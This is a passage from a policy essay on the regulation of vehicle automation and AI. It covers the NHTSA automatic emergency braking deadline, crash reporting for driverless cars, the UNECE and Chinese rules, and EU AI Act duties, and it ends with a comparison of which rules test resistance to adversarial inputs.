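The legal deadline for automatic emergency braking is still 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, and it is taking comments. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models have had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also fears that carmakers may be unable to certify some cars, which it would then have to keep off the market, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

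The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary, and odd for a department that is speeding up the approval of driverless cars. The poor results in low light are a reason to give engineers more time, but they also show why the rule is needed, since most pedestrians killed are hit at night. NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for the daylight tests and postpone only the hardest tests.

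For automated driving, the main federal duty is to report crashes, which NHTSA has required of companies since 2021 under a standing order. The order at first covered any physical contact, but in June 2025 the agency raised the threshold closer to that for police reports. Raw totals can exaggerate the danger. Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but in 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, which would add little work because they already record it.

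### The UN regulation and China's rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring its vehicles after sale, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. These duties address several of the problems with using mileage as evidence of safety, because they apply before a car carries anyone and continue after each update.

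The UN adopted the rules as two texts because there are two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries, including most of Europe, whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Under its treaty, a new regulation can take effect only six months after the UN notifies the members, so it is unlikely to apply before 2027. The United States and China belong only to the other treaty, and the parallel text is not binding in either country until that country writes it into its own law. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology. That seems right, because their effect will depend on how rigorously each authority questions the safety cases it receives.

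China approves vehicles before sale and allows automated driving case by case. A 2023 notice from four ministries set up a pilot scheme for cars that drive themselves on set roads, and in December 2025 the government approved the first two models, from Changan and BAIC, for limited routes in Chongqing and Beijing. For driver assistance, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025, planned to apply to new models from January 2027.

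### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it largely leaves out cars, which are governed by vehicle approval law. For cars, the Act only requires the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules. Vehicle approval law has required every new car sold in the EU since July 2026 to brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. This requirement applies years earlier than the US equivalent, FMVSS 127, but the UN test behind the EU rule was written for daylight, while FMVSS 127 also tests in the dark.

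EU law gives more attention to machinery. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in a product that needs an outside assessment. A separate machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires that assessment for safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A robot whose protective stop depends on a learned person detector could need the assessment, while a robot that stops for any object probably would not. The robot standards mostly cover whether a stop works once triggered.

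The Act classes face recognition software that picks people out of a crowd as high-risk, and bans police from most live use of it in public places. Software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as in face login, is not high-risk under the Act.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as face searches, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

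### Which rules cover deliberate attacks

| Rule or standard | Ordinary conditions | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Braking for dummies by day and in the dark | No test |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without any fault | Left to security standards |
| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | Outside its scope | Carmaker must find and treat threats, with no fixed test |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Accuracy and robustness | Resistance to adversarial inputs, from December 2027 at the earliest |
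| ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099, for face checks | Refusals of real users | Fake faces and injected video |

The AI Act is the only law in the table that names adversarial inputs, and it exempts cars and face login, the two products where people have most reason to worry about such inputs. Face login has voluntary tests in which a laboratory attacks the system, but a carmaker can meet every rule here without anyone testing its cameras with a printed pattern.

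For vehicles, it is defensible to prioritize dark roads over adversarial clothing, which injures far fewer people. But NHTSA could cheaply cover part of both problems by changing the test dummy's clothes. A reflective jacket would test for the failure that IIHS found in two of three cars. A shirt with an adversarial pattern would be a weaker test, because carmakers would train their systems against any pattern the agency published. Testers would have to compute a new pattern each year and keep it secret until the day of the test.
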